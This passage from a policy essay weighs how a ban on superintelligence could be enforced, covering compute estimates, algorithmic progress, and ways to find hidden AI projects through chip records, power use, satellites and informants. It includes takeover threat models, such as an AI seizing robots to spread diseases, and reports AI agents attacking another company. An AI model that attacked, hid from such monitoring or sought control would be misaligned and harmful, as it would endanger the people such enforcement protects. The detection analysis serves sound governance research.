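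Nielsen takes the danger more seriously than Tabarrok does and doesn't want to dismiss surveillance without considering it. He asks whether people could design what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would catch catastrophic threats and protect the freedoms people have today. He finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance has had little outside oversight or competition, because this leaves simple improvements to try. But he says surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing. If he is right, it may be hard to keep surveillance divided among several powers.

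### What a head start is worth

If people can defend themselves against a technology after it appears, they need not stop every project that might produce it. The most obvious defence against a superintelligence is another one that already exists and has more resources. On this view, one or more established systems could contain a latecomer, as police can contain an armed criminal without having prevented him from buying the gun.

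This depends partly on whether a lead lasts. If every developer's AI doubles in ability every six months, a project two years behind will always have one-sixteenth of the leader's ability. The lead may grow if AI systems begin to do AI research. If one developer reached Hendrycks and colleagues' tenfold speedup a year before anyone else, it could be about a decade ahead, measured at the old pace, by the time the next developer reached that speedup.

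But the follower can also learn from the leader's published work, or steal it. If progress eventually levels off, the follower will reach about the same level of ability, and the leader's only advantage will be having more chips, factories and robots. That might be enough to stop the follower from taking over the world, because a takeover requires resources that the leader already holds. It may not stop the follower from causing a lot of destruction, which can take far fewer resources.

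Yudkowsky does not expect a short lead to protect anyone. In the passage Critch quotes, he describes a careless laboratory destroying the world six months after a careful one has built its AI, or an open-source group doing so a year later. His example of a way to prevent this is burning all GPUs, not having the careful laboratory's AI defend everyone. The MIRI agreement similarly treats a single superintelligence anywhere as a likely catastrophe.

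### When attackers have the advantage

A defender with far more resources can still lose if each attack is cheap and every target needs its own protection. Suppose an engineered pathogen costs $1 million to make, and protecting one person from it costs $10. Protecting eight billion people would cost $80 billion, so the defender would need 80,000 times the attacker's budget. If better ventilation protected people against many pathogens, the same money would defend against many more attacks. Software is cheaper to defend in principle, because a company that fixes a flaw can send the fix to every customer at almost no cost.

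Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI often favours the attacker in the areas that matter most. Pathogens copy themselves, while a cure can take years to develop, and many viruses still have no cure. Software such as the Chrome browser gets frequent fixes, but the computers that run power grids and water systems may go without them for years or even decades. Some of these computers can't stop for an update, and the makers of others have gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the American attempt in the 1980s to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal and never became reliable enough to stop a large attack.

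Nuclear weapons show how cheap destruction can be once somebody has learned to produce it. Nielsen estimates that an American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per thousand tonnes of TNT equivalent, in 2023 dollars. He also imagines a planet with magnesium sand and carbon dioxide air. Fire would be almost unknown there until chemists learned how to start one, and then a single spark might burn the whole surface. He hasn't checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how a defender with every advantage might have no time to use it.

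A superintelligent attacker would have a further advantage over a human one because it couldn't catch a pathogen it released, while human attackers and their families could. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that takes over robots and uses them to spread several diseases. An established superintelligence might survive such an attack and even destroy the attacker, but by then most of the people it was supposed to protect could be dead.

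Deterrence would also be weaker if the attacker didn't care about surviving or couldn't be identified. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make cyberattacks harder to trace. But a latecomer that wanted to survive would have good reason to bargain with stronger systems before attacking them, and a superintelligence may be better than people at seeing this.

### The cost of dividing the lead

The argument that a strong system could contain a latecomer works best when that system is much stronger than everyone else's, which is the situation opponents of a single power want to avoid. If five states each had a fifth of the world's computing power, a new project would be small compared with all five together, but not nearly as small compared with any one of them. The five would have to cooperate quickly against an attack, even if some suspected that one of them had launched it. So under a balance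 of power, states would lose part of the head start that would make it safe to let rivals appear.

Relying on defence would also change what the authorities watched. An enforcer that must stop rivals from existing has to know about chips and researchers, whereas a defender has to know about attacks, which it might detect from sewage samples, network traffic or orders for synthetic DNA. Some of this monitoring would reveal little about individuals. But if an attack could kill most people within hours of the first sign, the defender would have to look for preparations, and would need much the same information as an enforcer.

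Some of this could be tested now. Researchers could set a weak AI to attack computer networks defended by a stronger one, and measure how much more computing power the defender needs to win. Health authorities could measure how long it takes to protect a whole city after the first sign of an unfamiliar pathogen. If defenders kept winning with only slightly more resources, even as the AI systems improved, it would be more reasonable to let some rivals appear. If a small attacker could regularly beat a defender a thousand times its size, a head start would give little protection.

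The tests would be least informative about the most dangerous case, in which a superintelligence finds a kind of attack that nobody had thought to include. Defenders might win every exercise before that happened. People who think such attacks are likely will want to stop rivals before they exist, even after good results, while people who think a world government would probably go wrong might accept a few bad results.

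## How much computing power a rival would need, and how fast that amount falls

The less hardware it takes to build a superintelligence, the more places an enforcer has to watch. These could range from a few thousand large data centres to every home. If about 50 chips were enough, the enforcer would have to watch universities and small companies as well as the data centres.

Estimates of the computing power a rival would need differ by a factor of at least 100,000, and nobody knows which is right. They are based on the largest training runs so far, comparisons with the human brain, and arguments about a method that nobody has invented. The requirement also falls every year as methods improve, so even a correct estimate would soon be out of date.

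### The largest training runs

When Aguirre proposed capping AI systems at 10²⁷ FLOP, nobody had trained a model with that much. The largest data centres could now do it in weeks. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. That could power nearly 700,000 H100 chips, if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling and other equipment. Those chips would need less than three weeks to do 10²⁷ FLOP.

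The size of these runs reflects what companies can afford, which may be very different from what a superintelligence requires. As far as outsiders know, no run has produced a superintelligence, so present methods may need much more computing power. But a better method might need much less, and companies in a race often buy more chips instead of waiting for one. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which was not far behind the best models of 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1/200 of Aguirre's cap. The size of a final run also excludes the computing power used in the experiments that taught the developer how to do it.

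### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain is the only system known to have human-level general intelligence, so researchers use it to estimate how much compute might be enough. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, mainly counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between those cells. If each cell fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, which is about what one H100 chip can do.

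Carlsmith's estimate is for running a system as capable as a brain. We can get a rough figure for training one by multiplying that estimate by the length of a human education, about 30 years or 10⁹ seconds. This gives between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²⁴ at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Carlsmith did not make this calculation, and there are good reasons to distrust it. Evolution shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and developers might have to spend a lot of compute searching for an equally good starting point. They would also have to write the software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard.

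The computing power needed to run a brain is also uncertain. Some detailed models of single neurons suggest that the whole brain might need 10²¹ FLOP per second, or 10³⁰ FLOP over thirty years, which is about what 30 million H100s could do in a year. Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the brain needs more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. He checked his range by scaling up from software that partly imitates the retina, and got between 10¹² and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, depending on the software.

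Carlsmith compares estimating the computing power needed to match the human brain to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Evolution had to build the brain from noisy cells with little energy, and many of those cells may do redundant work. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower number more convincing than those for a higher one.

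A human-level system would not be a superintelligence. But if one H100 could run such a system, a data centre with 100,000 of them could run 100,000 copies, and together those might be far more capable than any group of people.

### A method that might need one gaming computer

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that a different method, closer to how the brain learns, will. He argues that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has much the same structure throughout, and that the instructions for building it fit in a small genome. Humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets with the same brain design. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning method exists and that someone will eventually find it.

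He guesses that people could then train a human-level AI from scratch on about one consumer graphics card. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could do it, and he thinks that knowing where all the giant data centres are would help only a little. He also expects that, once the method produced anything impressive, 30 person-years of work or less would take it the rest of the way to superintelligence.

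Byrnes defends the hardware figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from Carlsmith's calculation, uses values near the bottom of each range, and gets an upper limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for running a human-level AI. The RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold to gamers, does about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Byrnes thinks the real requirement might be a hundred times lower, because a computer would not have to imitate neurons. A laptop multiplies two numbers almost instantly but would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He says he gives no justification for the factor of a hundred.

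That missing justification matters for training, which Byrnes compares to raising a child for 20 years. At his upper limit, training would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. One RTX 4090 would need about 24 years to do this, or three months with the hundredfold saving, so a lone hobbyist is a threat only if something like that saving is real. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored, would need only about six weeks even without the saving.

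Byrnes says he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, most likely because researchers might miss some principle that the brain uses and make up for it with extra hardware. Memory is another weak point in his estimate. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, then raised this to 100 after considering Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 graphics card has 24 gigabytes. The researcher Jacob Cannell argues that training would need about 1,000 graphics cards for their memory alone. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the median estimate for running a human-level AI was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or 3,000 times Byrnes's upper limit, though he thinks its test for "human-level" was easier.

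The table converts these estimates into hardware, at 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100.

| Basis of the estimate | Total FLOP | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty years at the bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10²² | 1, in about four months |
| Twenty years at Byrnes's upper limit | 6 × 10²² | 2 |
| Thirty years at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 10²⁴ | about 30 |
| Thirty years at the top of Carlsmith's range | 10²⁶ | about 3,000 |
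| Aguirre's cap, above any run before his proposal | 10²⁷ | about 30,000 |

The smaller estimates all depend on a method that decades of brain research have not found. The brain is good evidence that such a method is possible, but it gives little indication of when someone will discover it. To be safe against it today, an enforcer would have to watch a very large number of people because of an invention that might be fifty years away.

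### Three measurements of the fall

The compute a rival needs could also fall gradually, as algorithms become more efficient. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold fall each year, based on *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). The researchers collected more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023, each measuring how well a model predicted text in one of two standard collections, Wikitext and the Penn Treebank. They then fitted formulas that separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to yearly factors between 5.3 and 1.8.

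Skill at predicting text is an imperfect measure of a model's ability to do useful work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, combines many tests of ability into a single scale. Its main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six a year. The researchers compare models that one company trained in similar ways at different sizes to estimate how much capability a developer gains from extra compute alone. They attribute the remaining improvement to better methods.

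The answer depends heavily on that first step. Suppose models improve by 0.4 points a year at a fixed compute budget, the median in one of the paper's direct comparisons. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.5 points, a year of better methods has the same effect as about six times as much compute. If the tenfold increase adds 0.8 points, the figure is only about three times, and if it adds 0.4 points, ten times. The estimate of how many points a tenfold increase adds comes from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

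MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a much faster fall, based on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of 13 levels on an index of ten common benchmarks, it identifies the first model to reach that level and each later model that did so with less compute than any before. It then fits a line through these models to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward levels with better data was about 60-fold.

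A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes the fast rates easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute required would fall about 40-fold in a year.

### Why the measurements disagree

Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers have since made large gains in post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. MIRI's comparison includes those gains, as well as distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Training the small model can take little computing power partly because someone else has already used the computing power needed to train the large one.

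MIRI distinguishes "catch-up", the rate at which the computing power needed for an existing capability falls, from frontier progress, the extent to which better methods help developers reach a new capability. The builders of the first superintelligence could not distil it from an earlier one, so the rate of 60 probably overstates how quickly their hardware needs are falling. Once a superintelligence existed, catch-up would be the right measure for everyone else, particularly if they could query it or steal a copy. An enforcer that used a gatekeeper would therefore have to keep the gatekeeper's outputs away from people who might train on them.

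Some of the difference is measurement error. MIRI's method picks the model with the least compute at each level, so it tends to pick models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version gave a factor of 200, partly because of mistakes in the underlying database. Comparing models released close together can also give absurd results. A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks gives the example of a fivefold difference in compute between models released a month apart, which would look like progress of 5¹² times a year, or about 244 million times. At one level in MIRI's data, xAI's Grok 3 came first, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with roughly a tenth of the compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute, not because methods improved tenfold in a week.

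In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that such a wide spread of results shows the method is unreliable, and that newer models are more likely to have been trained specifically for the benchmarks. He still thought threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress. He forecast that the compute needed to match one particular DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance of a result between 2-fold and 200-fold.

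Estimates based on the price of using AI are lower. MIRI cites research that found the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, with algorithms accounting for about a threefold fall after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly gain in training efficiency at severalfold, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

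An enforcer can probably only estimate a wide range for how fast the required computing power falls. A threefold drop per year is a reasonable low estimate for recent progress, and a 16-fold drop is plausible for copying something that already exists. The 60-fold figure depends too much on a few steep trend lines to plan around, but ignoring it would be risky.

### From sixteen chips to one

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. These estimates assume that the chips run at half their peak speed and use low-precision arithmetic, which is faster. Both times would double with the more precise arithmetic that Scher and colleagues use in their definition of an H100-equivalent.

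If methods improve threefold each year, then after one year a single chip does work that takes three chips today. After two years it does the work of nine, and after about two and a half years the work of 16. The number of years needed to reach 16 is the logarithm of 16 divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor. The table applies this formula to the other rates, to an RTX 4090 (about a twelfth of the speed of an H100), and to the gap between the limits in the MIRI agreement and in Aguirre's plan.

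| Yearly improvement | One H100 does the work of 16 | One gaming card does the work of 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 years | 4.8 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.5 years | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 1 year | 1.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 8 months | 15 months | 20 months |

Byrnes reported that people had bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s by January 2023, a few months after the card came out, and that most seemed to be in private homes. So at sixfold progress, an enforcer that began by looking for groups of 16 H100s would, three years later, have to look for hardware that at least 130,000 people already own.

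Scher and colleagues think that what 16 H100s can train today is probably safe, so one gaming card that matched them would not be dangerous in itself. The danger comes when a small group can train a superintelligence. Suppose that takes 10²⁸ FLOP with present methods, a number chosen only for illustration. Sixteen H100s can do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so methods would have to become 20,000 times more efficient before those chips could finish the training in a year. This would take nine years if efficiency improved threefold each year, five and a half years if it improved sixfold, and a little under two and a half if it improved sixtyfold.

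If a rival needed ten times the estimated computing power, the enforcer would gain about two more years if that requirement fell threefold a year, but only seven months if it fell 60-fold. Errors in the estimate therefore matter less when progress is fast. The enforcer can gain more time by slowing the research that lowers the requirement.

### Whether progress would continue under a ban

The rates above come from years in which companies could run experiments of any size they could pay for. Under a ban on large training runs, progress might be much slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute may explain most of the measured gains. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, so measurements of how methods improved over time also included how they improved with scale.

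The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on the scale of the training run. One was the switch from older networks called LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. If the benefits shrink in smaller runs, a group with 16 chips would gain less from new methods than the headline rates suggest, and the dates in the table above would be too early.

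Discovering new methods may also require large experiments. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. The team found that researchers had needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm the most important improvements, and could not simply have scaled up small versions.

Both findings concern current kinds of AI, and they do not rule out a method that works well on small machines. A developer can also use what companies learned from large experiments before a ban. If better data is responsible for most of the recent gains, as Epoch AI suspects, people who select or write training text could make some progress without ever running a large experiment. Scher and colleagues anticipate this and include choosing and generating data in their definition of restricted training methods.

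Algorithmic progress would have to slow a great deal for the ban to last. If it fell from 3 times a year to 1.3 times, one H100 would match 16 after about ten and a half years instead of two and a half. To delay that for 30 years, an enforcer would have to hold progress to less than 10% a year. Limiting large experiments alone is unlikely to achieve this, so a ban meant to last for decades has to restrict research as well. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer alone cut the compute required about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size would remove roughly two of the two and a half years it takes one chip to match 16 at the threefold rate.

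### AI systems that do the research

The plan to monitor thousands of scientists assumes that only people can do the research. If AI systems had the same skills, anybody with access to one could do the work, and monitoring scientists would be much less useful.

AI systems could also speed up progress without any new hardware. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers in a data centre find a way to halve the compute that each of them needs. The same chips can then run 2,000. Progress accelerates if the larger group finds the next halving faster than the previous one, and slows if each halving is so much harder that even twice as many researchers need longer. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls the accelerating case a "software intelligence explosion" and warns that limits on hardware would not prevent it. The evidence that major advances need large experiments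 makes acceleration less likely, because the extra researchers would have to wait for the same chips.

Such a project could also look innocent. AI researchers working on theory or small experiments would not need fast connections between chips, so the slow cables that inspectors might require would not stop them.

How close AI systems are to this is hard to measure, and the most detailed figures come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Writing code is also only part of research, which requires choosing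 the question and judging the result.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. These systems save researchers a lot of time but don't yet replace them.

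An independent test found a similar limit. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to settle much, and companies may have better systems than those tested.

Even so, the evidence undermines Scher and colleagues' assumption that inspectors could mostly leave the use of existing models alone. A system that does days of skilled work under direction can help a small team that already knows what it wants to try. Inspectors would find this hard to detect, because requests to improve a training method can look like ordinary programming. AI companies already scan requests for signs that someone is making a biological weapon, but many more customers write software than ask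 about pathogens.

Companies could instead make their models refuse all work on AI training, which would intrude less than reading requests. This would stop harmless uses, such as a hospital training a small model to read scans, unless officials approved exceptions. It also wouldn't restrict models that developers have already published, because people can run those on their own machines without sending requests to a company, and can retrain them to remove their refusals. Once published models are good enough at AI research, an enforcer would have to monitor even clusters far too small to train a superintelligence.

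## How reliably hidden projects could be found

Inspectors can check an AI project only if somebody declares it or an outsider finds it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to what another is doing, and its examples include the size of a training run and the results of safety tests. Researchers are fairly optimistic about checking declared projects but much less optimistic about finding undeclared ones.

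### Checking a known site

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. According to the paper, states could probably check rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building and installing special hardware.

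*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, which use the chips' own security features, sensors and network taps outside the chips, and people. Layers help because a violator has to get past all of them. If three independent checks each miss 10% of violations, one violation in 1,000 gets past all three. But if a shared weakness makes all three miss the same violations, together they still miss 10%.

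AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that low-tech monitoring is good enough if governments have the political will. Others think a slowdown would have to wait years for better hardware, because the Chinese government might tamper with any system that monitored its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten give a reason to agree with the article. When all the chips are in one building, an operator can cut their power from a single point, which would make it easy to follow the MIRI agreement's rule on switching off chips that inspectors can't check. Confirming that a building has no power is also much easier than confirming what thousands of chips are calculating.

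Inspectors might shut down a lot of harmless work. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the MIRI proposal, Aaron Scher acknowledges that harmless and dangerous uses of AI are hard to tell apart.

### Records, electricity and satellite images

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so sales records are a good place to start looking for undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip makers and server companies. They expect that even secret government programmes got their chips through a traceable channel at some point.

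Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or about 78%, to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten secret data centres of 100,000 chips each, or for 62,500 groups of 16, the largest size that the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored.

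Electricity use could also help reveal a hidden data centre. One H100 chip uses 700 watts, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of them would draw about 130 megawatts. Scher and colleagues point out that a site this large needs transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. They suggest that inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter, which uses a comparable amount of power, to check that none has been turned into a data centre.

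Finding sites by their electricity use works less well for smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size, and many factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines use as much. Inspectors could visit all of these places. But a site with 100 H100s uses about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those.

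Satellites can photograph data centres both during and after construction. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish AI data centres from above: cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. An analyst who checked every few months would probably see several stages of the work, such as land clearing and roofing.

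Small sites are harder to find because they look like other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten write that 10,000 H100s need large cooling towers, which are rare on buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 uses cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning. They cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but small sites' ordinary cooling equipment is a physical reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

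An image also doesn't reveal who is using the computers. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as one method among several.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 or more H100s if nobody was trying to hide them, but could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if somebody was. These limits come from a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

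### People who know about it

A data centre also needs people to build and run it. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, equipment sellers and the technicians who maintain the cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also lists spies and accidental leaks as sources of information, and estimates that states could use all of these sources within a year.

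A large project is much more likely to leak than a small one. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that nobody reports it for a year is about 8% if 500 people know and about 78% if 50 do. The 0.5% is an illustration, and the true figure would depend on how much people feared the project and what would happen to them if they spoke.

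Scher and colleagues rate each method by the size of site it could help find. The table gives the smallest group of H100s for which they call a method "very useful". A dash means they think the method is somewhat useful at best.

| Method | Government searching its own country | Governments checking on each other |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Electricity use | – | 10,000 |
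| Inspections | 100 | 100 |
| Interviews and informants | 100 | – |
| Watching the black market | 16 | 16 |
| Whistleblowers | – | 16 |

Whistleblowers matter more when one country is checking on another, because a foreign government can't search company records or question people freely. The table's ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tested them against a real secret project. No method in the table is useful for finding a single chip.

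Chips could also report their own location. Scher and colleagues propose offering the necessary software with security updates to encourage owners to install it. They expect this to help mainly with individuals who own small groups of chips.

### Smuggled chips

American export controls are the nearest thing to a test of how well governments can keep track of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

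Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. First, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000. Second, it estimated how many dealers in China were selling smuggled chips and how many chips each sold, which gave about 700,000.

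Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total by the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ChinaTalk estimate and half of Epoch AI's both build on the think tank's work.

The most important number for an enforcer is the share of smuggling that gets detected. Epoch AI's middle guess is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Even 80% would be far too low for an enforcer that must find every project.

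Detection can also come late. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports charges against three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged $2.5 billion of orders through a company in Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth of servers reached China. An FBI official said the defendants had used false documents and fake equipment to deceive auditors. If the allegations, which a court has yet to rule on, are true, a group with 1,000 of the chips could have finished many illegal training runs before the charges were brought, since each run at the MIRI agreement's upper limit would take 12 days.

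Officials may have overlooked simple warning signs. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, some say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer, a company in Bangkok, lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space the servers needed. Nvidia disputes that this was a warning sign and says a start-up's plans to grow in a friendly country are good for America.

A treaty might work much better than export controls. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal in China, and the Chinese government has little reason to help enforce an American policy against itself. If China had joined the treaty and feared a superintelligence, its police would be looking for the same chips. But chips already smuggled in would still be there, and many buyers are small. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is more than the MIRI agreement allows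 in an unmonitored group and too few for satellites to find.

### The record of nuclear inspections

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods as possible models for AI. The agency checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Iraq, Iran and Syria all did secret nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepting the agency's inspections.

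In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found nothing missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which Iraq had started about nine years earlier. Some of the work had taken place at a research centre that the agency was already visiting. In response, the agency adopted stronger rules in 1997 that give inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but only in countries that accept them.

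In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported the next year that Iran had admitted working on enrichment for 18 years. The large plant became public within about two years of the start of construction, but the earlier, smaller-scale work had stayed hidden for much longer.

Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, and Israel bombed it in September 2007. American officials said in 2008 that they had seen the building in satellite images before they knew what it was, and that photographs taken on the ground confirmed that it was a reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

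These projects came to light through a lost war, an exile group and photographs from the ground, not through routine inspections. This supports giving whistleblowers and intelligence agencies a large role in any AI treaty. It also suggests that an enforcer can have the evidence for years without understanding it.

Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that are hard to clean up, so nuclear inspectors can find evidence of it later. In 2003, inspectors found traces of enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop even though Iran had renovated it. Training an AI leaves no such residue in the building. If the owner has deleted the records and moved the trained model, which is only a file, inspectors who find the chips may learn nothing about how the chips were used.

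Inspectors would also have to detect hidden AI projects more reliably than they detect covert nuclear programs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites nuclear inspectors' own assessments, which put their chance of detecting a covert attempt at about 90%. At that rate, the chance of catching all of ten attempts would be about 35%.

### How long a project could stay hidden

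There seems to be no published estimate of how many years a secret AI project could avoid detection. Koopmanschap and Barten say that what intelligence agencies could achieve is hard to judge from public information.

Iraq's secret nuclear programme stayed hidden for about nine years, Iran's for 17 and Syria's for six. The average is about 11 years, or roughly a 9% chance of discovery each year, but this is a crude estimate from only three cases. The true average could be longer, because some programmes may never have been found, or shorter, because intelligence agencies sometimes knew about a project before the public did.

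A secret site with 10,000 H100s would take a little over three years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's cap. With a 9% chance of discovery each year, it would have about a 74% chance of finishing undetected. If training methods became six times more efficient each year for three years, the same site could do the equivalent work in under a week. The enforcer would then have to find the project before training began.

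Recognising what an AI system has done can also take time, even for the company that runs it. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to trace an attack on another company to its own AI agents, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

### A hundred attempts a year

If people make 100 attempts a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that none succeeds is about 90% over ten years. Over a century, or 10,000 attempts, it is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, about 37%. A regime could therefore go a decade without a failure and still be more likely than not to fail within the century.

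To hold the risk over a century to 1%, the enforcer would have to cut each attempt's chance of success to about one in a million. If every undetected attempt would produce a superintelligence, the enforcer would have to catch all but one in a million. If only one undetected attempt in 100 would, catching 99.99% of attempts would be enough. Deterrence also helps, because halving the number of attempts reduces the risk about as much as halving each one's chance of success.

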